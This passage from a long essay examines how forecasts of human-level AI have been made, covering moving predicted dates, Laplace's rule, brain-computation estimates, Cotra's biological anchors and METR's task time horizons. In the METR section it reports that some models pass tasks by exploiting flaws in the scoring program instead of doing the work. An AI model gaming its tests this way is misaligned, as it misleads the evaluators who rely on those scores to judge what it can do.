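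Calendar years make it possible to test whether a predicted event is getting any closer. Let $D(t)$ be the date that somebody predicts in year *t*. Between two predictions, the date moves at an average speed of

$$s=\frac{D(t_2)-D(t_1)}{t_2-t_1}.$$

If *s* is 0, the predicted date stays the same and the wait shortens by a year every year. If *s* is 0.5, the wait shortens by half a year every year, so a predicted wait of 20 years lasts 40 years. If *s* is 1, the date moves a year later every year and the wait stays the same. If *s* is above 1, the wait gets longer.

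Kurzweil's predicted date has a speed of 0 because it has stayed at 2029, which was 30 years away in 1999 and is now three years away. Good's date moved from 1979, the middle of his 1959 estimate, to 1994 in his 1970 estimate. It moved 15 years in 11 years, a speed of about 1.4 years per year, though he did not describe quite the same machine each time.

Across the whole dataset, AI Impacts found a correlation of only 0.13 between the year a prediction was made and how far ahead the predicted date was. The waits did not shrink as the years passed, so the predicted date moved back by roughly a year or more each year. The pattern differs between groups. The median date given by AI researchers was 1988 for predictions made before 2000 and 2051 for later ones. That shift of 63 years is about the length of the entire record, so their predicted date moved later faster than time passed. Among futurists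 the median barely moved, from 2031 to 2030. Each of these medians comes from only 6 to 16 people, and different people were predicting in the two periods, so "always twenty years away" at best describes the field as a whole, not everyone in it.

The speed at which a predicted date moves reflects what people believe, and a steady belief may still be false. Kurzweil's speed is 0, but it would also be 0 if he had ignored all the evidence since 1999. Each year without human-level AI should push a forecaster's median date slightly later, unless good news about progress offsets this. Kurzweil's steadiness is reasonable if he was always nearly certain that human-level AI would not arrive before the late 2020s, or if AI has progressed about as fast as he expected.

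### When constant nearness is not a mistake

An event can stay 20 years away without anybody having made an error. Suppose that parity has a constant hazard rate, or yearly chance of arriving, of *h*. The median wait *m* is the time after which the chance of having had no success falls to one-half:

$$(1-h)^m=\tfrac12,\qquad m=\frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-h)}.$$

With *h* at 3.5 percent, *m* is 19.5 years. The formula contains no starting date, so the median wait is about 20 years whether it is calculated in 1976, 1996 or 2026. Radioactive atoms behave the same way, since an old atom is no closer to decaying than a new one. Someone who gave a median wait of 20 years in all three years could have been right about the odds each time, even though the predicted date moved at a speed of exactly 1.

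A long series of failures counts against this defence. AI researchers usually date their field from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, which makes 70 years without success. The probability of failing for that long is 8 percent if the yearly chance of success is 3.5 percent, and 49 percent if the yearly chance is 1 percent. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely in 1956 should now think the lower one six times as likely as the higher.

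The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a general way to learn from such a record. His rule of succession treats the yearly chance as fixed but unknown, with every value from 0 to 100 percent equally likely at the start. After *n* years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is

$$\frac{1}{n+2},$$

and the chance of failing for another *m* years is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

After 70 years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/72, or about 1.4 percent. The median wait is one year longer than the period of failure so far, so it is 71 years. Under this rule, each further year of failure lengthens the median wait by a year and so moves the median date two years later.

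| Median date as seen from | Constant 3.5% | Laplace's rule | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 2019 | 2043 | 2029 |
| 2012 | 2032 | 2069 | 2029 |
| 2026 | 2046 | 2097 | 2029 |
| Speed *s* | 1 | 2 | 0 |

We should therefore expect a sensible person who knows only that nobody has succeeded yet to keep moving the predicted date later, as Good did. Receding dates don't prove bad faith, or even bad reasoning.

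### What Davidson adds

When *n* is 0, Laplace's rule gives the absurd result that the Dartmouth researchers had a 50 percent chance of building a human-level machine in the first year, by 1957. If each month counts as a separate attempt, the chance for that year rises to 92 percent. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson treats the 50 percent starting value as the rule's main fault and replaces it with a more plausible one. He was estimating when computer programs would do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost.

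His model has four inputs:

- the chance of success on the first attempt;
- how quickly failures should lower that chance;
- the year when serious attempts began;
- what counts as one attempt.

With Davidson's preferred setting for the second input, a chance of 1/*X* on the first attempt falls to 1/(*X* + *n*) after *n* failures. Laplace's rule is the case where *X* is 2. Davidson chose a range for *X* from 100 to 1,000, with 300 as his central value, after looking at how often other ambitious research fields had reached their goals and how often technology had transformed the nature of work. After 70 years of failure, the central value gives a median wait of 369 years and a 0.27 percent chance of success in the next year, compared with 1.4 percent under Laplace's rule.

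The last input, the unit used to count attempts, can raise the estimate. Davidson doubts that a calendar year is the right unit, because a year of research in 2020 involved far more people and computing than a year in 1960. So he also counts attempts by percentage growth in the total work done by researchers, or in the computing power used for the largest AI systems. Both have grown quickly, so these methods count many attempts in a few recent years. With his central values, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4 percent if he counts years, 8 percent if he counts researchers' work and 15 percent if he counts computing. Laplace's rule gives 20 percent for the same period. He combined the versions, gave some weight to AGI being impossible, and arrived at 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Other inputs that he found plausible gave between 1 and 18 percent for 2036.

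The decades of failure account for only a small part of why a figure of this kind is low. Going from *n* = 0 to *n* = 70 lowers the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/370. Davidson likewise argues that anyone who puts the chance by 2036 below about 5 percent must be relying mainly on a belief, formed before the research began, that success would take hundreds or thousands of years.

### Why evidence of progress can outweigh the models

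Davidson asks his readers to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956. Each year this person learns how many people and how much computing went into AI research, and that nobody has built AGI yet, but never hears of systems such as Deep Blue or GPT-4. Davidson therefore calls his result a prior, a starting probability that people should revise when they look at what AI systems can do.

The size of the revision depends on how much more likely the observed progress would be if AGI were coming by 2036 than if it were not. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the revised odds. Davidson's 8 percent is odds of 8 to 92. If the progress since 2020 is five times as likely with AGI coming by 2036, the odds become 40 to 92 and the probability 30 percent. If it is 20 times as likely, the probability becomes 63 percent, and Davidson's low and high estimates of 1 and 18 percent become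 17 and 81 percent. The prior still matters, but a few years of informative evidence can count for more than 70 years of knowing only that nobody has succeeded.

Laplace's rule and the constant hazard rate also leave out such evidence. Under both, every year without success counts the same, whether that year's machines could barely play draughts or could pass for a person in a five-minute chat.

But the pioneers also had evidence of progress. In 1961 Minsky pointed out that the IBM 704 was solving problems about ten times as difficult as it had two years earlier. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, many of Minsky's colleagues believed that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human thought. They treated gains in a few narrow skills as gains in all abilities, and so gave their evidence far too high a ratio. The evidence of the 2020s deserves a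 higher ratio than theirs did, because it covers many more abilities, including most of those on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. It would deserve a lower one if the missing abilities were not improving with the rest. GPT-5 scored no higher than GPT-4 at storing new memories, and the lack of that ability could delay parity however good machines become at mathematics.

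## Dating parity from the complexity of the brain

Davidson's person in isolation knows how long people have been trying to build a human-level machine, but not how big the task is. The brain gives some idea of how big, because it is the only thing known to have the full range of human abilities. The oldest quantitative way to date parity is to estimate how much computation the brain does, then extend the trend in computing to the year when machines will do as much.

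### From the retina to the whole brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it fairly well, and engineers had already written programs that do a similar job for robots. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, reasons as follows:

1. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second.
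2. A robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes $10^{9}$ (a billion) instructions per second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about $10^{14}$ instructions per second.

The last step is the least certain, because it treats the brain as a hundred thousand retinas. The result also depends on whether size means volume or number of neurons. Moravec puts the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion, so scaling by neurons would give only $10^{12}$. An earlier estimate, which he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, did scale by neurons (with different counts) and came to $10^{13}$.

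Moravec expected cheap machines to reach the required speed in the 2020s, according to the abstract of *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*. He thought the price mattered more than the speed of the fastest computer. The best supercomputers of 1998 were already close to that speed, but he doubted that anyone would use a $20 million machine to make one artificial human when millions of real ones were available to hire.

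In his 2005 book, Kurzweil added two estimates of the same kind. Software that located sounds as well as people do needed $10^{11}$ calculations per second, and the brain regions responsible contain at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons, which gives about $10^{14}$ for the whole brain. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region that coordinates movement, needed $10^{8}$, or 10,000 per neuron, which gives $10^{15}$ for the brain's $10^{11}$ neurons. Kurzweil used $10^{16}$ to be conservative. He thought that copying a particular person's mind, which requires modelling each connection between neurons, might take $10^{19}$.

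Kurzweil takes the agreement between these estimates as a sign that they are about right. But each estimate starts with a region that engineers could already imitate and scales it up to the size of the brain. The cerebral cortex, which handles planning and language, is the part he calls the least understood. If it does something more demanding than those regions do, all the estimates are too low.

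The most thorough attempt is Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods:

- Count the signals that cross the connections between neurons, about $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ a second, and allow 1 to 100 operations to model each. This gives $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ operations per second.
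- Scale up from a region that machines can already imitate, as Moravec did.
- Use the brain's energy supply to set a ceiling. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least $3\times10^{-21}$ joules, so the brain's 20 watts could erase at most about $7\times10^{21}$ bits a second. If each operation erases a few bits, the brain cannot do much more than $10^{21}$ operations.
- Compare how fast brains and computers move information around. Carlsmith got no firm figure from this method.

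Joe Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ operations per second is enough to match the brain, and put the chance that more than $10^{21}$ are needed at less than 10 percent. Both estimates assume the right software, which he said might be very hard to create.

Some estimates are much higher than Moravec's. Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2015 that a single neuron does a great deal of processing internally, and estimated about $10^{21}$ operations per second for the whole brain. He expected this to put brain-like computing out of reach for the rest of the century.

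### How far a wrong estimate moves the date

The estimates in the last few paragraphs differ by a factor of up to a billion, which would normally make a forecast useless. Exponential growth makes the errors less serious. If the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every *d* years, an estimate that is too low by a factor of *F* makes the predicted date too early by

$$\Delta t=d\,\log_2 F.$$

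A factor of 100 is 6.6 doublings, so it moves the date by less than 7 years if the doubling time *d* is one year and by 13 years if *d* is two. Kurzweil calculates that a thousandfold error would delay his dates by about 8 years, a millionfold error by 15 and a billionfold error by 21. A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, so he is assuming a doubling time that starts at under ten months and then shortens.

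His confidence depends on that assumption. Carlsmith's range from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ covers 13.3 doublings. If the range is right and each doubling takes a year, hardware parity can be dated to within 13 years. If each takes two years, the window is almost 27 years wide, which is little better than a guess. Growth could also slow before computers reach the required level. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, a December 2025 essay, Dettmers argued that AI chips had almost no room left to improve.

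### Computers that are fast enough

Most of the doublings have already happened. Nvidia's B200 chip, which AI companies began installing in large numbers in 2025, can do about $2.2\times10^{15}$ operations per second at the precision common in AI training.

| Estimate of the brain | Operations per second | B200 chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | $10^{14}$ | one-twentieth of a chip |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | $10^{15}$ | about half a chip |
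| Kurzweil | $10^{16}$ | 5 |
| Kurzweil, to copy a particular person | $10^{19}$ | about 4,500 |
| Dettmers | $10^{21}$ | about 450,000 |

A cluster of 100,000 of these chips does about $2\times10^{20}$ operations per second, which is 20,000 times Kurzweil's main figure for one brain and a little over two doublings short of the level that Dettmers thought unreachable this century. These are peak speeds, and programs rarely reach more than half of them, but a factor of two is small compared with the differences between the figures in the table.

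Moravec predicted the power of an affordable machine more accurately than Kurzweil did. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that cost $1,600 in 2022, does about $1.6\times10^{14}$ operations per second, so $1,000 bought roughly $10^{14}$. Moravec had predicted that figure for the 2020s, while Kurzweil had expected $1,000 to buy $10^{16}$ by around 2020, a hundred times as much. Kurzweil was more accurate about supercomputers, which he expected to reach $10^{16}$ early in the 2010s. Japan's K computer did so in 2011.

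That was fifteen years ago, and nobody has yet built a machine that matches people at every ability on a reasonable list. This does not refute Kurzweil, who wrote that computing capacity is "necessary but not sufficient" and allowed about another decade for the software. But it shows that little of his date came from the brain. Once the hardware exists, the date of parity depends on how long the software takes, and we can't work out from the number of calculations a brain performs whether that is ten years or a hundred.

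Hardware does affect progress in software. Dettmers (2015), who disagreed with Kurzweil's figures, noted that researchers had good ideas for neural networks in the 1990s but could not use them until graphics chips made computers fast enough. Progress was then rapid. So a date for hardware comparable to the brain may be a reasonable guess at when researchers can start trying out the right ideas, if they have them.

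### Whether a short genome means a simple brain

Kurzweil argued separately that the software would not take long to develop. The human genome contains about 800 million bytes, but much of it is repetitive, and Kurzweil estimated that it would compress to between 30 and 100 million bytes. He pointed out that this is smaller than Microsoft Word. Slightly more than half of the genome describes the brain. A grown brain contains about a billion times as much information as the genome, but much of that information follows repeated patterns. For example, the genome specifies the basic wiring of the cerebellum once, and the growing brain repeats it billions of times. Kurzweil therefore held that the brain's design is about a billion times simpler than the brain.

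The biologist P. Z. Myers objected in 2010 that genes specify proteins, not a wiring plan. A brain develops through an enormous number of interactions between those proteins, the cells they make up and the outside world. The genome can be short because it relies on the chemistry of a growing embryo. Anyone who wanted to derive a brain from the genome would have to simulate that chemistry too, or understand it well enough to take short cuts.

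Kurzweil replied that he expected people to grasp the brain's principles within two decades, not one. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, answered that the timescale made no difference, because Kurzweil had no reason to name any date apart from a general faith in exponential growth. Myers seems to be right. The length of a design limits how much there is to find, but even a short design can take a very long time to find, just as a forty-character password can take a very long time to guess.

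The genome argument does support a different conclusion, which is that genes can't specify the brain's connections individually. The brain has about $10^{14}$ connections, and the compressed genome's 100 million bytes is $8\times10^{8}$ bits, or less than one bit for every 100,000 connections. The rest of the detail in the brain's wiring must come from repetition, chance and experience. Moravec drew this conclusion in 1998, when he compared the young brain to a block of marble that learning carves into an individual sculpture. Building an intelligent machine may therefore require only a fairly compact learning method and a great deal of experience. AI companies build their models in much this way, using training code that is tiny compared with the hundreds of billions of numbers in the finished model.

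### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn’t Near*, the best-known attack on Kurzweil's timetable. They accept that computers will be fast enough, but they argue that nobody can write the software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, and that this understanding will not come at an exponential rate. In their view, research on the brain advances irregularly because it depends on insights that nobody can schedule. It also gets harder as it goes on, an effect they call the complexity brake, because each level of detail requires more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories.

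They didn't think scanning a brain would avoid the problem. In an example that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes, a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because one also has to know how the parts work together.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks Allen and Greaves's argument into steps. They argue that software for human-level AI has to come from understanding the brain, duplicating it or building something equivalent from scratch, and that each is unlikely by 2045. AI Impacts replies that they give too little evidence to judge. Even if progress is slow and there is far to go, one can't conclude that researchers will miss a particular date without measuring both the speed and the distance.

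Kurzweil replied in the same magazine, *Technology Review*, that Allen and Greaves had mistaken the complexity of the brain for the complexity of its design, and he repeated the genome argument. His other point, which has held up better, was that Watson, the *Jeopardy!* winner, had got its knowledge from 200 million pages of text and not from programmers entering it by hand.

In another early reply, *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) went further and argued that people can copy a system they don't understand, as long as they can scan it. This is a weak answer to the bird example, since a scan of the parts may not reveal how they behave. But the broader claim, that people can build intelligence without understanding it, has turned out to be largely correct because of training, not scanning. Developers choose a type of network and a way to adjust it and supply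 the data, and training determines the rest. Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, writes that AI is about to transform society "yet we hardly understand how it works".

So Allen and Greaves were wrong that software of this kind has to wait for a theory of cognition. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, although its makers cannot explain in detail the process that produced it. The brake may still apply to abilities that training has not supplied. If more data and larger networks do not bring better long-term memory, somebody may have to work out how a mind stores past events, and Allen and Greaves could be right about how long that takes. Their conclusion that there will be no Singularity by 2045 could still turn out to be right.

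### From running a mind to training one

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computation needed to *run* a mind. But people learn for decades before they can do skilled work, and an AI model also has to learn, which takes vastly more computation than answering a question. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy set out to estimate the computation needed for this learning in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. She defined TAI, or transformative AI, as AI with an effect on the world at least as great as that of the Industrial Revolution. This is not quite the same as parity, though machines that matched people at most work would surely qualify.

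An anchor is a quantity from biology that might indicate how much computation the training will take. The simplest is the computation a brain does in a human lifetime. A 30-year-old has lived for about $10^{9}$ seconds, so at Carlsmith's $10^{15}$ operations per second the brain has done about $10^{24}$ operations. Evolution is at the other extreme. Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems of our ancestors and their contemporaries did about $10^{41}$ operations over a billion years.

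| Anchor | What the training has to match | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to adulthood | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network learns from tasks that take seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with tasks that take hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with tasks that take months or years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes, and very long tasks | 10% |
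| Evolution | All nervous systems over a billion years | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent was for the possibility that none of these would be enough. The "horizon" is how long a system has to work before it gets feedback on how well it did. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, so each training example takes little computation. If each example consists of running a business for a year, it takes a year's worth of the model's computation. Each step from one horizon to the next multiplies the computation needed for training by about a thousand.

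To turn these amounts into dates, Cotra forecast how fast computing would get cheaper, how much companies would spend on one training run, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. Her median date was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she now thought that AI able to automate AI research would be enough, and much of that research is programming, where a model gets quick feedback on whether its work succeeded. The date moved ten years earlier in two years, so its speed *s* was −5.

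### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in a December 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He recalled that Moravec had already used brain computation in a 1988 book to predict strong AI by about 2010. He also noted that Cotra's median was 30 years away, and repeated a joke he credits to Charles Platt that AI forecasts always put strong AI 30 years away.

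His main argument is that the brain's use of a resource doesn't determine how much of it a different kind of machine will use. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Computation looks like a better measure only because it sounds closer to thinking. A machine might need far more or far less of it than the brain, depending on its algorithm. Forecasters would have to know the algorithm to work out how much computation it needs, and if they knew it, they wouldn't need the comparison with the brain.

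His claim has often held for particular abilities. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone, with a tiny fraction of the brain's computing power, while self-driving cars have needed vastly more practice than teenagers do. If the ratio of what machines need to what people need varies this much between abilities, we cannot use a single figure for the brain's complexity to date parity in all of them.

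In Yudkowsky's essay, which is partly a dialogue, a character who speaks for Open Philanthropy replies that the model already allows for better algorithms. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the organization, made a more convincing reply in his own name. He valued the anchors as rough bounds rather than as a way to pick a year. The evolution anchor, for example, puts a number on Chalmers's argument from evolution, because people who had as much computation as evolution used should be able to match what it produced. This seems right, but the bound is very loose. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about $2\times10^{25}$ operations to train GPT-4. The evolution anchor is 52 doublings above that, and Shulman and Bostrom's point that evolution may have been lucky applies to this anchor too.

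The GPT-4 figure is also about twenty times the lifetime anchor, yet the model scored only 27 percent on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. So a lifetime's worth of computation was not enough for parity with the methods of the time. Cotra had expected this and therefore gave the anchor little weight.

Cotra's larger error, in the other direction, was to assume that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) later estimated that the halving had taken about eight months for language models, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years cuts the computation by a factor of 16, while halving every eight months cuts it by a factor of about 33,000. The two results differ by a factor of about 2,000, which is more than the difference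 between one of Cotra's horizons and the next.

In a 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander credits the report with predicting how far larger training runs would take AI, but judges its date about twenty years too late, mainly because it underestimated algorithmic progress. This partly supports Yudkowsky, who had said that the method could not predict algorithmic progress and that 2050 was too late. But he had also expected AGI to need methods quite unlike those of 2020, and the leading models of 2026 are still large neural networks that learn from data, much as Cotra assumed. The faster rate of algorithmic progress that corrects her forecast came from tests of language models and could not have come from studying the brain.

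## Dating parity from the growth of measured abilities

Tests of language models showed what was wrong with Cotra's forecast, so it makes sense to extrapolate from the test results themselves instead of comparing machines with the brain. But most tests have a top score. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that AI models now master each new test so quickly that nobody can draw a long-term trend through the results, and scores on its harder replacement aren't comparable. In 2025 METR proposed a measure without a top score, the length of the tasks that a model can complete, and many forecasts of human-level AI now depend on it.

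### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task that it can complete at a stated success rate. Length here means the time a skilled person needs, so a model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR pays specialists in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For some tasks METR has to rely on estimates.
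2. The AI model tries every task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at each length of task, then finds the lengths at which that chance is 50 percent and 80 percent.

The curve has the form

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/H)^{\beta}},$$

where *t* is the length of the task, *H* is the 50 percent horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of only 27 minutes. The curve through those two points has a β of about 0.58. It gives the model a 71 percent chance on a one-hour task and a 43 percent chance on an eight-hour one.

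These are averages over very different tasks. METR first measured GPT-5's horizon at a little over two hours. Of the tasks about that long, GPT-5 succeeded every time at a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
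| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

The figures in the first four rows come from the enlarged set of 228 tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January. They may be up to 20 percent too high, because in March METR corrected an error in its calculations. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the figures for Opus 4.6, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives those for Mythos Preview.

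The doubling time depends on the period and on the tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. For models released since 2024, METR's new tasks give a doubling time of 89 days and its old tasks give 109. Another common figure is four months, which METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentioned as the possible pace of 2024. Lee warns that nobody can tell whether the latest acceleration is real, because the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide.

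METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), progress was still exponential on some abilities, but models were weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding.

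### From a trend to a date

Suppose that a model has a horizon of $H_0$ at time $t_0$ and that horizons double every *d* months. Models then reach a target horizon $H^*$ at

$$t^*=t_0+d\,\log_2\frac{H^*}{H_0}.$$

Going from 16 hours to a working month of about 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings, and going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 7. The table's starting point is mid-March 2026, when METR tested Mythos Preview.

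| Doubling time | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 7 months | March 2028 | April 2030 |

All six dates are fairly close, which explains much of the alarm about METR's chart. But more than three years separate the earliest from the latest, and the formula doesn't determine which target amounts to parity. If the target is a 40-year career, or 80,000 hours, reaching it takes 12.3 doublings, which would end in March 2029 at the fastest rate and in May 2033 at the slowest.

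The starting value matters less. The interval for Mythos Preview, from 8.5 to 55 hours, spans 2.7 doublings, or about 11 months if each doubling takes four months. Its horizon may also be longer than 16 hours, which would make every date in the table too late.

### Whether a long horizon amounts to parity

The first problem is that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for another ability is a thousand times shorter, catching up takes about ten more doublings, which is 40 months at four months each, or longer if that ability is improving more slowly. METR's chart mostly tracks abilities that are among the first to reach parity, but machines won't have parity on a whole list of abilities until they reach it on every one.

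The pace in software may also not be typical of other work. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check an answer automatically. That acceleration may not carry over to teaching a class or running a hospital ward.

Reliability is another difficulty. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complains that 50 percent success is no measure of reliable performance. An assistant with a 50 percent chance of success on each task would finish a series of ten, each depending on the one before, about once in a thousand attempts. With an 80 percent chance on each task, it would finish about once in nine. If the curve for Opus 4.5 held for very short tasks, its 99 percent horizon would be about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish that figure, because measuring it would take many more short tasks, and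 a few broken ones would distort it.

METR bases a task's length only on successful human attempts, so its time horizon doesn't compare a model's failure rate with a person's. A model that finished half of all eight-hour tasks might be far below professionals or close to them, depending on how often professionals fail at those tasks.

METR's task set also has very few tasks long enough to test current models. In January it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, so a couple of lucky runs can change the result a lot. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set.

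Cheating adds to the uncertainty. Some models pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work, so METR's staff check suspicious runs and rescore them. For one model in 2026, the horizon was either 11 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. The difference is 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

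Ordinary work is messier than any of these tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR compares the specialists it timed to new hires, who have to work out things that an experienced colleague already knows. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are so contrived, and the sample of people so small and biased, that the chart is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace workers. That is too strong, since a model that goes from three-minute to twelve-hour programming tasks in three years has improved at programming. But METR's own research supports part of his complaint. When METR showed code changes by AI agents to the people who maintain the software, they would have rejected roughly half of those that had passed the automatic tests.

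The November update tested judgement more directly. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its employees considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are much closer to a research director's work than to the debugging tasks on which the horizon rose quickly.

A horizon also doesn't measure cost, which matters for HLMI. METR has proposed a separate measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI and a person achieve equal improvement. The AI achieves more on smaller budgets and the person on larger ones. In METR's contest to speed up the training of a small language model, the six AI models had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300, according to The Decoder.

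### What happens on real research tasks

OpenAI and Google have published success rates for the tasks that their researchers actually give to AI. The technology writer Ramez Naam uses these rates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to calculate an 80 percent horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A person who knows the field may need only a tenth of the time that METR's specialists take, which would explain only part of the gap.

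Naam also argues that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, seems to contradict him. From March to October, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours.

The two claims are more consistent than they first appear. We can treat the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoints of their ranges, and fit the kind of curve METR uses to each month's results.

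| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend. The 80 percent horizon rose only about 30 percent over the whole period, the slow growth Naam describes. The agents got much better at attempting long tasks without getting much more dependable on short ones.

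This calculation is rough because each curve has only two points, and the 80 percent figures extend it to tasks far shorter than those in either group. The close match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since his figure includes an adjustment that this one leaves out. Researchers may also give the agents harder work as they improve, which would make their progress look smaller than it is. The averages also combine very different success rates. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

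Still, the choice between the two trends changes the date by more than a decade. The length of task that models complete with 80 percent success must double 9.3 times to grow from 16 minutes to a working month. If each doubling takes four months, models reach that length in November 2029. At the pace of the 80 percent horizon in the table, about 19 months per doubling, they reach it in 2041.

### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

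The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland, has made the best-known attempt to turn such trends into dates. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI companies might automate their own research during 2027 and build superintelligence soon afterwards. Witkin quotes the group calling METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

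The group uses the horizon trend to estimate when AI could do all the coding at an AI company, rather than treating any particular horizon as parity. It estimates the horizon this would require and extends the trend to that length. It then estimates how much such systems would speed up research, and projects the faster research forward until machines surpass the best people. Choosing the required horizon depends heavily on judgement, because METR's clean tasks are easier than a company's real ones and nobody knows how much longer the horizon must be to compensate. Raising the requirement from one working year to a hundred adds 6.6 doublings, or about 27 months at four months each.

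The shape of the trend matters even more. The forecast behind *AI 2027* gave considerable weight to the possibility that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. If the first takes four months, all the later ones together take

$$4\,(0.9+0.9^2+0.9^3+\cdots)=36\ \text{months},$$

so the horizon becomes infinite 40 months after the start, or in July 2029 if we start from Mythos Preview. Like von Foerster's curve for population, this one has a date built in.

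An infinite value is less absurd here than it was for population. If machines ever match people at tasks of every length, including projects that take years, there will be no length at which the machines' success rate drops below one-half, so their measured horizon will have no upper limit. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so anyone who expects parity should expect the horizon to grow faster than exponentially at some point. But this doesn't tell us when the faster growth will begin, or whether it already has. METR reports that an exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve did.

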